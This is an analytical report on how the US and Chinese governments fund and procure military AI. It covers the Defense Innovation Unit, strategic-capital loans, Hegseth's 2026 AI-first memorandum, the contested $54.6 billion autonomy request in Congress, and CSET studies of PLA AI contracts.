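The Defense Innovation Unit, founded in 2015, uses other transactions to buy from commercial firms. It publishes a military problem, asks for short proposals and pitches, and aims to award a prototype contract within 60 to 90 days. Doug Beck, then its director, told Congress that the unit received 2,436 proposals in fiscal 2024 and awarded 81 prototype contracts worth $403.8 million, or about one contract for every 30 proposals. At those odds, it would not be worth the invented company's while to spend $1 million on a bid, but a short pitch costs far less.

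The unit told GAO that 51 per cent of its completed prototypes between fiscal 2016 and 2023 had gone into production. Beck later put the share at 56 per cent. The rate is respectable, but it excludes unfinished projects and counts small and large orders equally. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, concluded in 2023 that the department had never turned its better buying methods into a repeatable system.

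The unit also offers prizes, which leave more of the risk with firms because the government pays only those that do well. Its current head, Owen West (2026), told Congress about a $100 million prize challenge for software to task and coordinate autonomous systems. The unit launched it in 2025 with the Navy and DAWG, the Pentagon's group for autonomous warfare. West told DefenseScoop (2026) that he would also start scoring the unit on how much it lowers the military's "cost per kill". That may suit cheap attack drones, but it is a poor measure of logistics or intelligence software.

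### Loans and guarantees

Venture investors prefer software to factories because it needs little equipment. The Pentagon set up the Office of Strategic Capital in 2022 to lend to companies in industries it considers critical. Borrowers get terms a bank might not offer and keep their shares. Congress has to set aside only the expected cost of the loans, mainly from defaults, so a small appropriation can support a lot of lending. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided $97.8 million to support up to $4.4 billion in loans and guarantees, or about 2 cents per dollar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Strategic Capital*.

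The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital received more than 200 applications, for a total of $8.9 billion, when it offered its first $984 million in equipment loans, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported. The office's director, David Lorch, has since said that its lending authority has grown to over $210 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding*. That is the most the office may lend, and by late May 2026 it had provided $1.25 billion, some of it conditional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026).

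Lorch now wants to make loans mainly of $1 billion to $5 billion, whereas the old equipment loans were capped at $150 million. Loans of that size may finance chip plants or mines, but they are of no use to a 20-person AI company. Loans also do not make up for a lack of orders, because a firm without customers cannot repay them.

### State-backed venture funds

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that the CIA helped set up in 1999, uses public money to buy small stakes in startups whose products could help intelligence agencies. It usually also pays the startups to adapt their products for those agencies. The startups get cash, a first government customer and a sign to other investors that their products are useful. Palantir was one of its early investments. NATO and several European governments have since set up funds or programmes for defence startups.

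A startup can have In-Q-Tel as a shareholder and still sell little to the government. It is also hard to tell whether a company would have raised the money without In-Q-Tel, because In-Q-Tel invests alongside private funds. No study as careful as the one on Air Force grants has answered that question for In-Q-Tel.

### Promised purchases

A government can also promise to buy a product before it exists, provided it meets agreed standards. The government pays nothing if the firm fails, and the firm can show the promise to its investors. Large military orders for integrated circuits did something similar in the early 1960s.

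A Pentagon programme called APFIT pays for the first production runs of new technology, mainly from small and nontraditional suppliers. Its awards passed $2 billion in 2026, and the latest round included its first award for software alone, according to GPS World. These orders help a firm move from prototype to production, but a military service still has to pay for the next batch.

The announced value of a contract is often the maximum the government may spend rather than the amount it has committed to spend. The US Army gave Microsoft a ten-year agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets. After technical problems and delays, the Army had committed about $1.4 billion by April 2025 and planned to hold a new competition. Congress votes on most defence spending every year, so a firm cannot be sure that the next budget will fund even a promise made in good faith.

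### Data, computing and test ranges

Military data and test ranges are among the most useful things a government can offer an AI company, and companies cannot buy them. Armed forces hold years of drone video, radar tracks and sonar recordings, which a company needs for its software to recognise military targets. They also have ranges where a drone maker can test its product against jamming, which American companies generally cannot legally do on their own. Ukraine can offer more realistic test conditions, and Bego notes that many Western companies use the war there to find out how good their technology is.

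The US government can attract firms by giving them access to its data, but this takes staff time and means giving up some control over the data. Much of the best data is classified, so a startup needs cleared employees and secure premises before it can see it. Access can also entrench the first company to get it, because a model trained on the data will probably beat a rival's in the next competition. Access to computing power is a weaker incentive because the Pentagon is short of it too.

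### How much private money has followed

Venture-backed defence startups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than twice the total for 2024, according to Bego. She puts all private defence investment that year at over $48 billion.

Neither figure is very reliable. Bego takes both from a report dated 5 August 2025 by PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, and that report cannot have counted money raised up to October. The two totals also differ sixfold, which shows how much they depend on which deals and companies count as defence. Other estimates she cites also show growth, such as a rise of around 80 per cent in EU venture investment in dual-use AI between 2024 and 2025, so a sharp increase is likely, though its size is uncertain.

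It is harder to say how much of the rise the incentives caused, because the war in Ukraine and higher defence budgets would have attracted investors anyway.

### Objections

Critics worry that these programmes make armed forces dependent on a few firms. Ten vendors received about 57 per cent of the Pentagon's spending through other transactions between fiscal 2021 and 2024, but four of them manage groups of companies and pass most of the money to members, so the figure overstates the concentration. The other six, including Lockheed Martin and Microsoft, received about 18 per cent directly. Defenders reply that the old system was concentrated too. Howell and colleagues document a wave of mergers among the largest defence contractors, whose innovation then declined relative to the rest of the private sector. New entrants should help, but AI could recreate the problem because only a handful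 of companies can build a frontier model and moving a military system to another supplier is expensive.

A government may also pay for work that firms would have done anyway. For open awards, the Air Force study is good evidence against this, because firms just below the cutoff did worse than those just above it, which got the money. Conventional awards produced no measurable benefit except perhaps more awards, which supports the critics. Requiring firms to raise matching funds screens out projects that nobody else believes in, but it also favours firms that could have raised the money without help.

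Military funding might also draw researchers away from civilian work. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tested whether public research money displaces private research, using data on industries in OECD countries and on French firms. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, which would make the funding look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, they used changes in predicted defence research spending, which depend less on how well a particular industry is doing.

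*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* finds that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research leads to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research. In a hypothetical industry with $100 million of public research and $400 million of private research, an extra $10 million from the government would bring in $20 million to $24 million more from firms. Productivity rose too, which suggests that the money did not just push up scientists' pay.

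This is good evidence against the simple claim that defence research crowds out private research, but it does not rule out diversion. Privately funded research can still be military, as when a company spends its own money to win a weapons contract. An industry that expands its research may also hire people away from other industries. Diversion is a bigger danger in AI than in most fields because leading researchers and advanced chips are scarce. The data also predate the generative AI boom, which made both scarcer.

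## The United States: strategy, budgets and purchases

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. In April the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for one group that works on drones and autonomy, about 240 times what the group received the year before. By early December Congress had not passed any of it. Hegseth's orders have produced the most visible results where the Pentagon could buy a finished commercial product, such as a chatbot.

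### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth set out his strategy in a six-page memorandum, dated 9 January, to his department's senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader.

| Project | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms compete to find and test new ways of fighting with AI, and against it |
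| Agent Network | AI agents that help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better AI-based simulations of combat |
| Open Arsenal | A quicker route from intelligence about enemy technology to new weapons |
| Project Grant | More active ways to deter enemies, with results that the Pentagon can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Leading commercial models for all 3 million personnel, on unclassified and classified networks |
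| Enterprise Agents | A standard method for building and using AI agents in office work |

Some of these aims are vague, especially Project Grant's, and others are hard to take literally. For example, Hegseth wants Open Arsenal to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", which may be possible for a software update to a jammer but not for anything a factory has to build.

The unit or office due to take over each project had six months, until 9 July, to demonstrate it. Project leaders report progress monthly to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. Each military service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the same approach.

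Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. This is demanding but feasible on an ordinary office network. It is harder on a secret network, because the supplier has to install the model on separate hardware and the Pentagon is already short of computing power. The rule probably favours large companies that already run classified cloud services. It also leaves little time for testing, a risk that Hegseth explicitly accepted.

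He gave the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which coordinates the Pentagon's AI work, the power to release any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael. He also gave the services 30 days to hand over up-to-date catalogues of their data. A memorandum of May 2021 had already told them to keep such catalogues, presumably without much success.

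A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly under Michael can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are rules the Pentagon set for itself and can drop without asking Congress. Hegseth lists security approvals for software, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring among the obstacles. Some of these rules only cause delay, but others help catch faulty systems before troops rely on them, and the memorandum has no criteria for telling them apart. Michael also receives the progress reports and hears the disputes over data, which makes him the official best placed to object to a waiver, but he is also responsible for speed.

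Future funding is to depend mainly on how much personnel use each AI system and how much it helps their missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Hegseth did not say how much the strategy would cost. He planned to pay for it from a reserve that the Pentagon holds back from other budgets, existing AI programmes, and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law from July 2025.

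### What the Pentagon had delivered by late 2026

GenAI.mil is the clearest success among the seven projects, although the Pentagon had opened it a month before the memorandum. By September, more than half of the workforce had tried it. Hegseth had ordered access at all classification levels, but in September the extension to secret and top-secret networks was still only planned.

The portal also shows a problem with tying budgets to usage. The number of users is a poor measure of value, because a tool that saves a few analysts a day's work each week can have far fewer users than one that tidies up emails. The number of agents is a poor measure too. Staff have created roughly 100,000 on the portal, which is what Enterprise Agents was supposed to encourage, but that total includes any that their makers tried once and abandoned.

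The five warfighting and intelligence projects are much harder to judge from outside. Their leaders report to two officials, Hegseth did not order them to publish anything, and he put some related initiatives in a classified annex. American forces adopted AI quickly in 2026, but Transportation Command built its own planning tools at the start of the Iran war, and Army Cyber Command set up its own task force for network-defence agents, so neither case is good evidence that the seven projects worked.

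The Pentagon's contracts with leading AI developers also predate the memorandum. It signed one with OpenAI in June 2025 and others with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, to develop prototypes for both combat and office work. Each has a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million when it announced OpenAI's. Google, OpenAI and xAI have since supplied chatbots for GenAI.mil, while Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military may use the company's models.

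Project Maven has gone further than any of these prototypes. Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System had a ceiling of $480 million in May 2024, and the Pentagon raised it to about $1.3 billion a year later. The system had over 20,000 users in spring 2025, about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. The last doubling coincided with the war with Iran, which gave commanders an urgent reason to use it. Maven had by then been running for nine years, and had taken seven years to reach the $480 million contract. A rule that new models be delivered in 30 days would not by itself shorten the time a military organisation needs to build its work around them.

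### From Replicator to DAWG

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary under President Biden, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The systems were meant to be cheap enough to lose in combat and to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The planned budget was about $1 billion over the same period.

*The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) reported doubts about whether the programme would survive, seven months before its August 2025 deadline and just before a new administration took office. At the deadline, the Pentagon had received hundreds of systems, not thousands, according to press reports. Some models were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to make in large numbers. The Pentagon had also struggled to find software that could coordinate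 drones from different manufacturers.

The Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in 2025 to succeed Replicator and take on the coordination problem. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, called it a "pathfinder" that works with companies to test drones and the "orchestration tools" that direct them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. He said the military services would run many of the resulting programmes. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reported in April that officials had otherwise shared little about DAWG's progress.

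A separate effort, the Drone Dominance Program, buys small drones through competitions called Gauntlets. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon planned to order about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second Gauntlet. That is already far more than was promised under Replicator, though an order for simple attack drones is easier to fill than one for systems that work together. A month later, Hegseth spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years.

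On 30 September Hegseth unveiled an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, officials were still setting deadlines for firming it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is the third organisation in a little over three years, after Replicator and DAWG, to take a leading part in the Pentagon's drone plans. These reorganisations may be sensible, but they make it harder for a company to know who will still be buying when its product is ready.

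### The $54.6 billion request

The Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. It can spend new money only after both chambers of Congress pass a bill and the president signs it, and the request was split between two kinds of bill. About $1.15 trillion was to come from annual appropriations, which in practice need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. The other $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority.

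The Pentagon put $1 billion of DAWG's $54.6 billion in its base budget and the other $53.6 billion in reconciliation, Breaking Defense reported. Hurst explained that the Pentagon has more freedom over when to spend reconciliation money, which suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology. The White House budget office also had a political reason for using reconciliation, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The office wanted to fund Republican priorities without having to accept matching increases in civilian spending.

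Republicans in Congress had doubts from the start. In April Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, told Air Force officials to put priority needs in the base budget or a supplemental request, according to the Congressional Research Service. By June senators who write the spending bills were also playing down the chances of another reconciliation bill for defence (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). That month Michael said the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone money if the bill failed (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Such cuts would be hard to make because many of those weapons have defenders in Congress.

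| Stage | Money for DAWG |
| --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Fiscal 2027 request, April 2026 | $54.6 billion, of which $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation |
| House committee's bill, June 2026 | $1 billion |
| Senate committee's bill, November 2026 | An additional $3 billion, spread across the services |
| Position on 5 December 2026 | No full-year appropriation |

The House figure comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* and matches the base request. Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (August 2026) compared the bills from three of the four defence committees and found no reconciliation money in any of them. By August, Republicans were working on a much smaller reconciliation bill, with $60 billion for defence, mainly to replace munitions and cover other costs of the Iran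 war.

The Senate committee moved part of the missing money into the annual budget. *Defense, 2027*, by the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, lists $6.2 billion for drone and counter-drone work, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If the $3 billion is on top of the $1 billion in the base request, the total is about $4 billion, or 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted. DAWG would control less than that because the committee spread the money across the services.

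The Senate Appropriations Committee objected more to the form of the request than to drones. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time money undercuts the stable signals companies need before they invest in research and factories. It adds that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money.

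Hurst's case for flexibility has some merit for drones, whose designs can become obsolete within weeks, but it does not rebut the senators' point about factories. The slow spending weakens the claim that the money had to come all at once. But it also means the Pentagon may still have tens of billions of dollars from the 2025 law, so a delay in Congress does not halt every project.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, Forecast International reported. They take control in January, so Republicans have only a few weeks left to pass a reconciliation bill on their own. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said on 23 November that Congress was "out of time" for one and that total defence funding would probably end up closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Coons may be partial, since Republicans hoped to use reconciliation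 to bypass his party, but the short time left supports his claim about timing.

A stopgap law keeps the government open until 11 December. Stopgaps generally hold spending at the previous year's level, and CSIS explains that the Pentagon cannot start new programmes or raise production rates under one unless Congress grants an exception. They also do not renew the previous year's reconciliation money. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* that the White House has asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes in the next stopgap, including missile and counter-drone programmes. Since fiscal 2000, the Pentagon has begun 21 of 27 fiscal years under a stopgap or a shutdown.

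The headline figure of $53.6 billion is misleading because 98 per cent of it depended on a bill that Congress has not passed. The increase of 24,000 per cent over fiscal 2026 is also misleading, because the $225.9 million used for comparison was one small group's budget. The Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems as a whole that year, according to DefenseScoop, and $53.6 billion is four times that amount. The two categories may not match exactly, but this comparison is much fairer.

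Much of the money was also for things other than autonomy. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down the $53.6 billion as follows.

| Purpose | Billion dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

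Collaborative autonomy, the software that lets unmanned systems work together, is the item most clearly about AI and accounts for about 8 per cent. The other items also include some AI, but these figures don't show how much.

Congress has not rejected military autonomy. The House committee's $1 billion would be more than four times DAWG's fiscal 2026 budget, and $4 billion would be about 18 times that budget, both unusually large one-year increases for a government programme.

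The gap between request and appropriation also matters for the security dilemma. A Chinese planner who expected Congress to fund the full request would prepare for a build-up more than ten times larger than either committee had approved. Chinese officials can read the committees' bills, but a cautious one might assume that the rest of the money would come later or was already in a secret budget.

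### Why AI spending is hard to count

Most military AI is a component of a larger system, so spending on it is hard to separate. For example, the Pentagon is developing collaborative combat aircraft, which are drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Their budget lines cover airframes and engines as well as the flight software. In April Hurst placed these aircraft in a $21 billion group that also included munitions and counter-drone technology. Counting the whole group as AI would greatly overstate AI spending, but leaving it out would omit some of the Pentagon's most advanced autonomous systems. Small attack drones are also hard to classify, since one may recognise its own target while another of similar price depends on a pilot throughout.

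Officials and journalists also categorize the money differently. Hurst described the $53.6 billion as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" and put counter-drone technology in the separate $21 billion. Oliverio includes $14.4 billion for counter-drone systems in the $53.6 billion, and attributes the whole sum to Drone Dominance instead of DAWG. Both sums may include counter-drone money, or the Pentagon may have changed its categories between April and October. Anyone who adds up the published figures could count the same money twice.

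CSIS counts about $103 billion of reconciliation money in a still wider category, "next-generation technology and autonomy", which covers AI, cheap autonomous systems and defences against drones. An unofficial dashboard with no named author, fedfm's *PB27 · Department of War · Inside Analysis*, puts AI at $58.5 billion of the fiscal 2027 request, including $46 billion for infrastructure. That leaves only $12.5 billion, so the total cannot include all of the DAWG money. Adding it would bring the total to about $112 billion with no change to the programmes themselves. These figures are only a rough guide, but they show how much the totals depend on definitions.

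Some of the AI work that Hegseth ordered is in the memorandum's classified annex, and intelligence agencies keep most details of their budgets secret. Unclassified documents can also lack detail. About 70 per cent of the reconciliation request was in accounts that the defense secretary's office manages for the whole department. CSIS found limited public information about what those accounts would pay for, so the largest proposed increases were among the least documented.

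Spending on everyday AI can also be hard to see because a command may buy chatbot licences from its office budget or have its own staff write a planning tool, as Transportation Command did. A tool written by staff may cost almost nothing beyond salaries the Pentagon already pays, yet it can change how a headquarters works more than an expensive prototype does.

The most reliable comparisons follow one programme under one definition from year to year. Cyber Command's fast-growing request for AI funding allows such a comparison, though Congress must still appropriate the money.

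## China: military-civil fusion in practice

China does not publish itemised budget requests as the Pentagon does, so outsiders cannot follow its military AI programmes through yearly appropriations, but they can read many of the notices the PLA posts online to find suppliers. According to these notices, the PLA buys AI from hundreds of small firms, but state-owned defence groups win the most valuable contracts. Researchers disagree about whether this makes military-civil fusion a success.

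### From Deng to Xi

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the country's civilian and defence industries since the end of the Mao era. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) starts its account in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration". Deng wanted state arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods as well, both to help the economy and to become more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the name "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Xi Jinping has put more weight on having civilian firms and universities contribute to the armed forces.

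Xi also reorganised the offices in charge. In 2016 his government broke up the General Armaments Department, which had long controlled weapons research and buying, and divided its work among several new bodies. A central commission for military-civil fusion followed in 2017.

Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues do not know why, but they find the goals unchanged. One plausible reason is that the term became a liability abroad, since American officials cite it when they restrict trade with Chinese firms. The latest Five-Year Plan covers the subject in a chapter on "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities", so someone who searches only for the old term could wrongly conclude that Beijing has lost interest.

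### How the policy is meant to work

A civilian firm that wants military work must first qualify as a supplier, which involves licences and strict secrecy rules. It can then bid for contracts on the PLA's online purchasing platforms. *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?* (Liao and Arostegui, 2026) reports that the PLA also publishes equipment catalogues that show firms what research it wants, and has set rules for how civilian contractors price their work. By 2022 the government had set up more than 30 industrial bases that offer tax relief, subsidies and infrastructure to firms entering the defence supply chain.

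Universities and state institutes do much of the research. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has close ties to the PLA, hosts a national engineering centre for drones. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is a civilian institution but has signed research agreements with state-owned makers of aircraft and warships. The government also wants the military and civilian sectors to share more facilities and align their technical standards more closely. If the standards match, the PLA can buy commercial parts without paying to have them redesigned.

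A firm's first military contract is often small, but McFaul and colleagues explain that a firm that does well on a public tender may later get contracts by invitation or without competition. These can bring higher margins than civilian sales, where rivals push prices down. Registered suppliers can also receive government subsidies. A firm may therefore have good reason to bid for a contract even if it expects to earn almost nothing from it.

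### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, at the end of its 5–12 March 2026 session, according to Nishanth P's *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare*. In the plan's military chapters, the government promises to speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and of ways to counter such forces. It also wants the PLA to make more use of its data and to build an "intelligent military system".

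These aims fit intelligentized warfare, the PLA's term for war shaped by AI and autonomous systems. The PLA expects this stage to follow mechanized and networked war, but under the plan it is to pursue all three at once while also upgrading its conventional forces.

According to Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, the references to unmanned and intelligent warfare are new to the Five-Year Plans of the Xi era, as is a promise of better "green channels", or fast tracks, for bringing advanced civilian technology into the armed forces. Tang takes this promise as a sign that the ordinary route still does not work well. Much of the rest of the plan repeats earlier ones, which he reads as evidence that past reforms fell short. The inference is reasonable, though governments also repeat policies that are working.

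The plan has a new part on military governance, including tighter budget management and better procurement. The *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, links these measures to corruption. It also counts more than 50 mentions of AI in the whole plan, many of them about factories, farms, finance and health. It predicts that the military drone programme will benefit from civilian work on robots and on the "low-altitude economy", China's name for commercial flying near the ground, mostly by drones. The military chapters contain no budgets or delivery targets for AI, so they show priorities but not the scale of the effort.

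### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied public award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They used keyword lists and an OpenAI language model to identify the notices about AI, and a person decided when the two methods disagreed. They counted anything that might help to build or use AI, such as drones, specialised chips and data labelling, but left out medical systems. Their keywords include general terms such as "data" and "server", so a few of the contracts may have little to do with AI.

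This produced 2,857 notices and 1,560 winners. The researchers looked up the 338 organisations that won at least twice and sorted them into three groups. They counted a company as a nontraditional vendor if it reported no state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Contracts | Known value | Average contract with a price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
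| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

(The two counts for state-owned enterprises follow from the study's other figures.)

Nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners were nontraditional vendors, and together they won more contracts than either of the other groups. But they averaged about three contracts each in two years, compared with about ten for a state-owned enterprise. State-owned enterprises received 63 per cent of the money known to have gone to repeat winners. Eleven of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90. The speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital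 won 20, the most of any nontraditional vendor.

The "nontraditional" label for Chinese vendors depends on what a company chooses to disclose, so a firm that hides its state owners counts as nontraditional. Liao and Arostegui give an example from outside the study, China Far East International Tendering, which presented itself as a civilian contractor but belonged to CETC. The American label does not depend on ownership, so figures for nontraditional vendors in the two countries are not comparable.

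The researchers did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won only once, which received roughly $148 million in total. If most of those were small private firms, the table understates how much public work such firms get.

### What public notices miss

About a quarter of the notices list no price. The 2,090 notices with prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. That is less than half the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract, which suggests that the PLA pays for most of its AI in other ways.

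The data exclude classified contracts and the invitation-only contracts that can follow a successful public bid. The notices also contain little information about AI in large weapons, which the PLA usually orders directly from state-owned groups. These gaps probably skew the sample towards newcomers, because the PLA has most reason to advertise a project when it wants bids from firms it does not already know. Nontraditional vendors therefore probably account for a smaller share of all the PLA's AI buying than of the contracts in these notices.

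The data are also an unreliable measure of trends. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. This is a rise of 20 per cent, although the study reports 16. The stated value rose by 12.5 per cent. Some of this growth may reflect a change in what the PLA made public, and the researchers could not compare the full years because they lack some notices from early 2023.

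McFaul and colleagues find that all three kinds of supplier won between 61 and 63 per cent of the contracts they bid for, which they take to challenge the idea that state-owned enterprises face little competition. The evidence is weak because each notice names at most three bidders, leaving out any other losers, and some contracts had no competition at all. A state-owned enterprise that wins 63 per cent of its bids for large contracts is also in a very different position from a startup that wins 61 per cent of its bids for small ones.

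### What the PLA asks for

A second CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines the stage before contracts are awarded, using more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in the same two years. The researchers translated the requests with a language model and read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting. They found no requests for major weapons.

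The PLA wants software that helps officers make decisions. Some of its requests are for systems that read news and social media to predict unrest or political crises abroad. Others are for systems closer to the battlefield, including one to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA values such tools partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement.

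Many requests aim at American strengths at sea and in space. The PLA wants AI that can pick out submarines in sonar data, track ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, and calculate satellite orbits. Some of this is dual-use. A model of ocean temperature helps fishing fleets, and it also helps submarine hunters because temperature affects how sound travels under water.

Another group of requests concerns what the PLA calls the cognitive domain, meaning people's beliefs, emotions and decisions. One is for a system that can collect video, audio and text in at least ten languages and swap faces in videos. Others are for tools to detect such fakes. The PLA also wants cameras that recognise masked faces and software that checks whether phone users have been gambling online, although it is often unclear whether the targets are soldiers or civilians.

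Most of the projects have small budgets, and the PLA often wants results within three to six months. This looks like prototyping, in which a buyer tries many cheap ideas and expects some to fail. Liao and Arostegui report that key military development projects normally run for three years and general ones for two, so the short deadlines probably apply only to a faster process for small purchases.

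Even the faster procurement track excludes some newcomers, since many requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years. The PLA has requested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer founded in 2023, which Probasco and colleagues cite as evidence that the rule has exceptions. But these requests don't necessarily require an exception, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and an older company could install them.

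The study shows what the PLA wanted, but the researchers have no evidence on whether the proposals led to working systems or whether any unit adopted them. They also chose not to count requests by type, so their descriptions of priorities rely on their own impression of the documents. Others cannot easily check that impression because the requests are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually.

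### The case that fusion works

The breadth of the supplier base is the best evidence that military-civil fusion is working. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and most are small. State-owned enterprises used to win the vast majority of military contracts, so it is a real change that hundreds of younger firms now win repeat business, even if their contracts are modest.

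A few of these firms sell complete systems as well as components and software. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, an armed drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call it one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned group supplying a complete military system. But Tengden's founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. Tengden is therefore a good example of what Beijing wants from fusion, but a weaker example of a private firm entering the defense market on its own.

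The PLA also has access to strong commercial AI models. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a US congressional report cites procurement records in which the PLA sought servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers have used the outputs of American models to train their own systems (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). These cases show that civilian AI reaches the PLA, but they are weak evidence of the effect of military-civil fusion, since any armed force can download an open model without such a policy.

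Liao and Arostegui are mostly critical of military-civil fusion, but they credit cooperation between universities, private firms and the military with helping to produce hypersonic weapons, drone swarms and AI-based command systems. It is hard to know what would have happened without the policy, because China's technology sector grew enormously over the same years and some of its firms would have sold to the PLA anyway. Nobody has compared Chinese firms that narrowly won and narrowly lost a military contract, as researchers have done for the US Air Force's small-business grants. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy caused the trends they found.

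### The case that it stalls

Ten state-owned conglomerates dominate China's defence industry. According to Liao and Arostegui, they have privileged access to state finance, and their executives hold the rank of vice-minister, which gives the conglomerates influence over the officials who buy from them. The resulting contracts often have vague specifications and flexible deadlines. CSET's figures show that the state-owned groups lead even in a young field where they have no long head start.

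Liao and Arostegui also cite a low return on assets at China's largest state-owned companies, 1.2 per cent compared with 3.2 per cent at large private ones. This is weaker evidence because the figure covers companies in every industry, not just defence.

Private firms face complex licensing, secrecy rules and poor protection for their intellectual property. By 2019 only about 2,000 civilian firms had approval as defence suppliers. The number has grown since, as CSET's count of 1,560 contract winners in AI alone suggests, although that count includes universities and state-owned firms. According to Tang, the PLA's own newspaper warned in 2019 that the policy was moving slowly or even stalling in some regions. A draft law on military-civil fusion has circulated since 2018, but the government has still not published it.

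Oversight is another weakness. The PLA sends representatives to check on contractors, but too few of them have technical training. By 2022 about 80 per cent of the representatives were civilians on contract, many of them straight from the private sector and unfamiliar with military procedures. No independent legislature reviews the spending. The PLA also publishes almost nothing about how its contracts turn out, so outsiders cannot tell how many prototypes lead to large orders.

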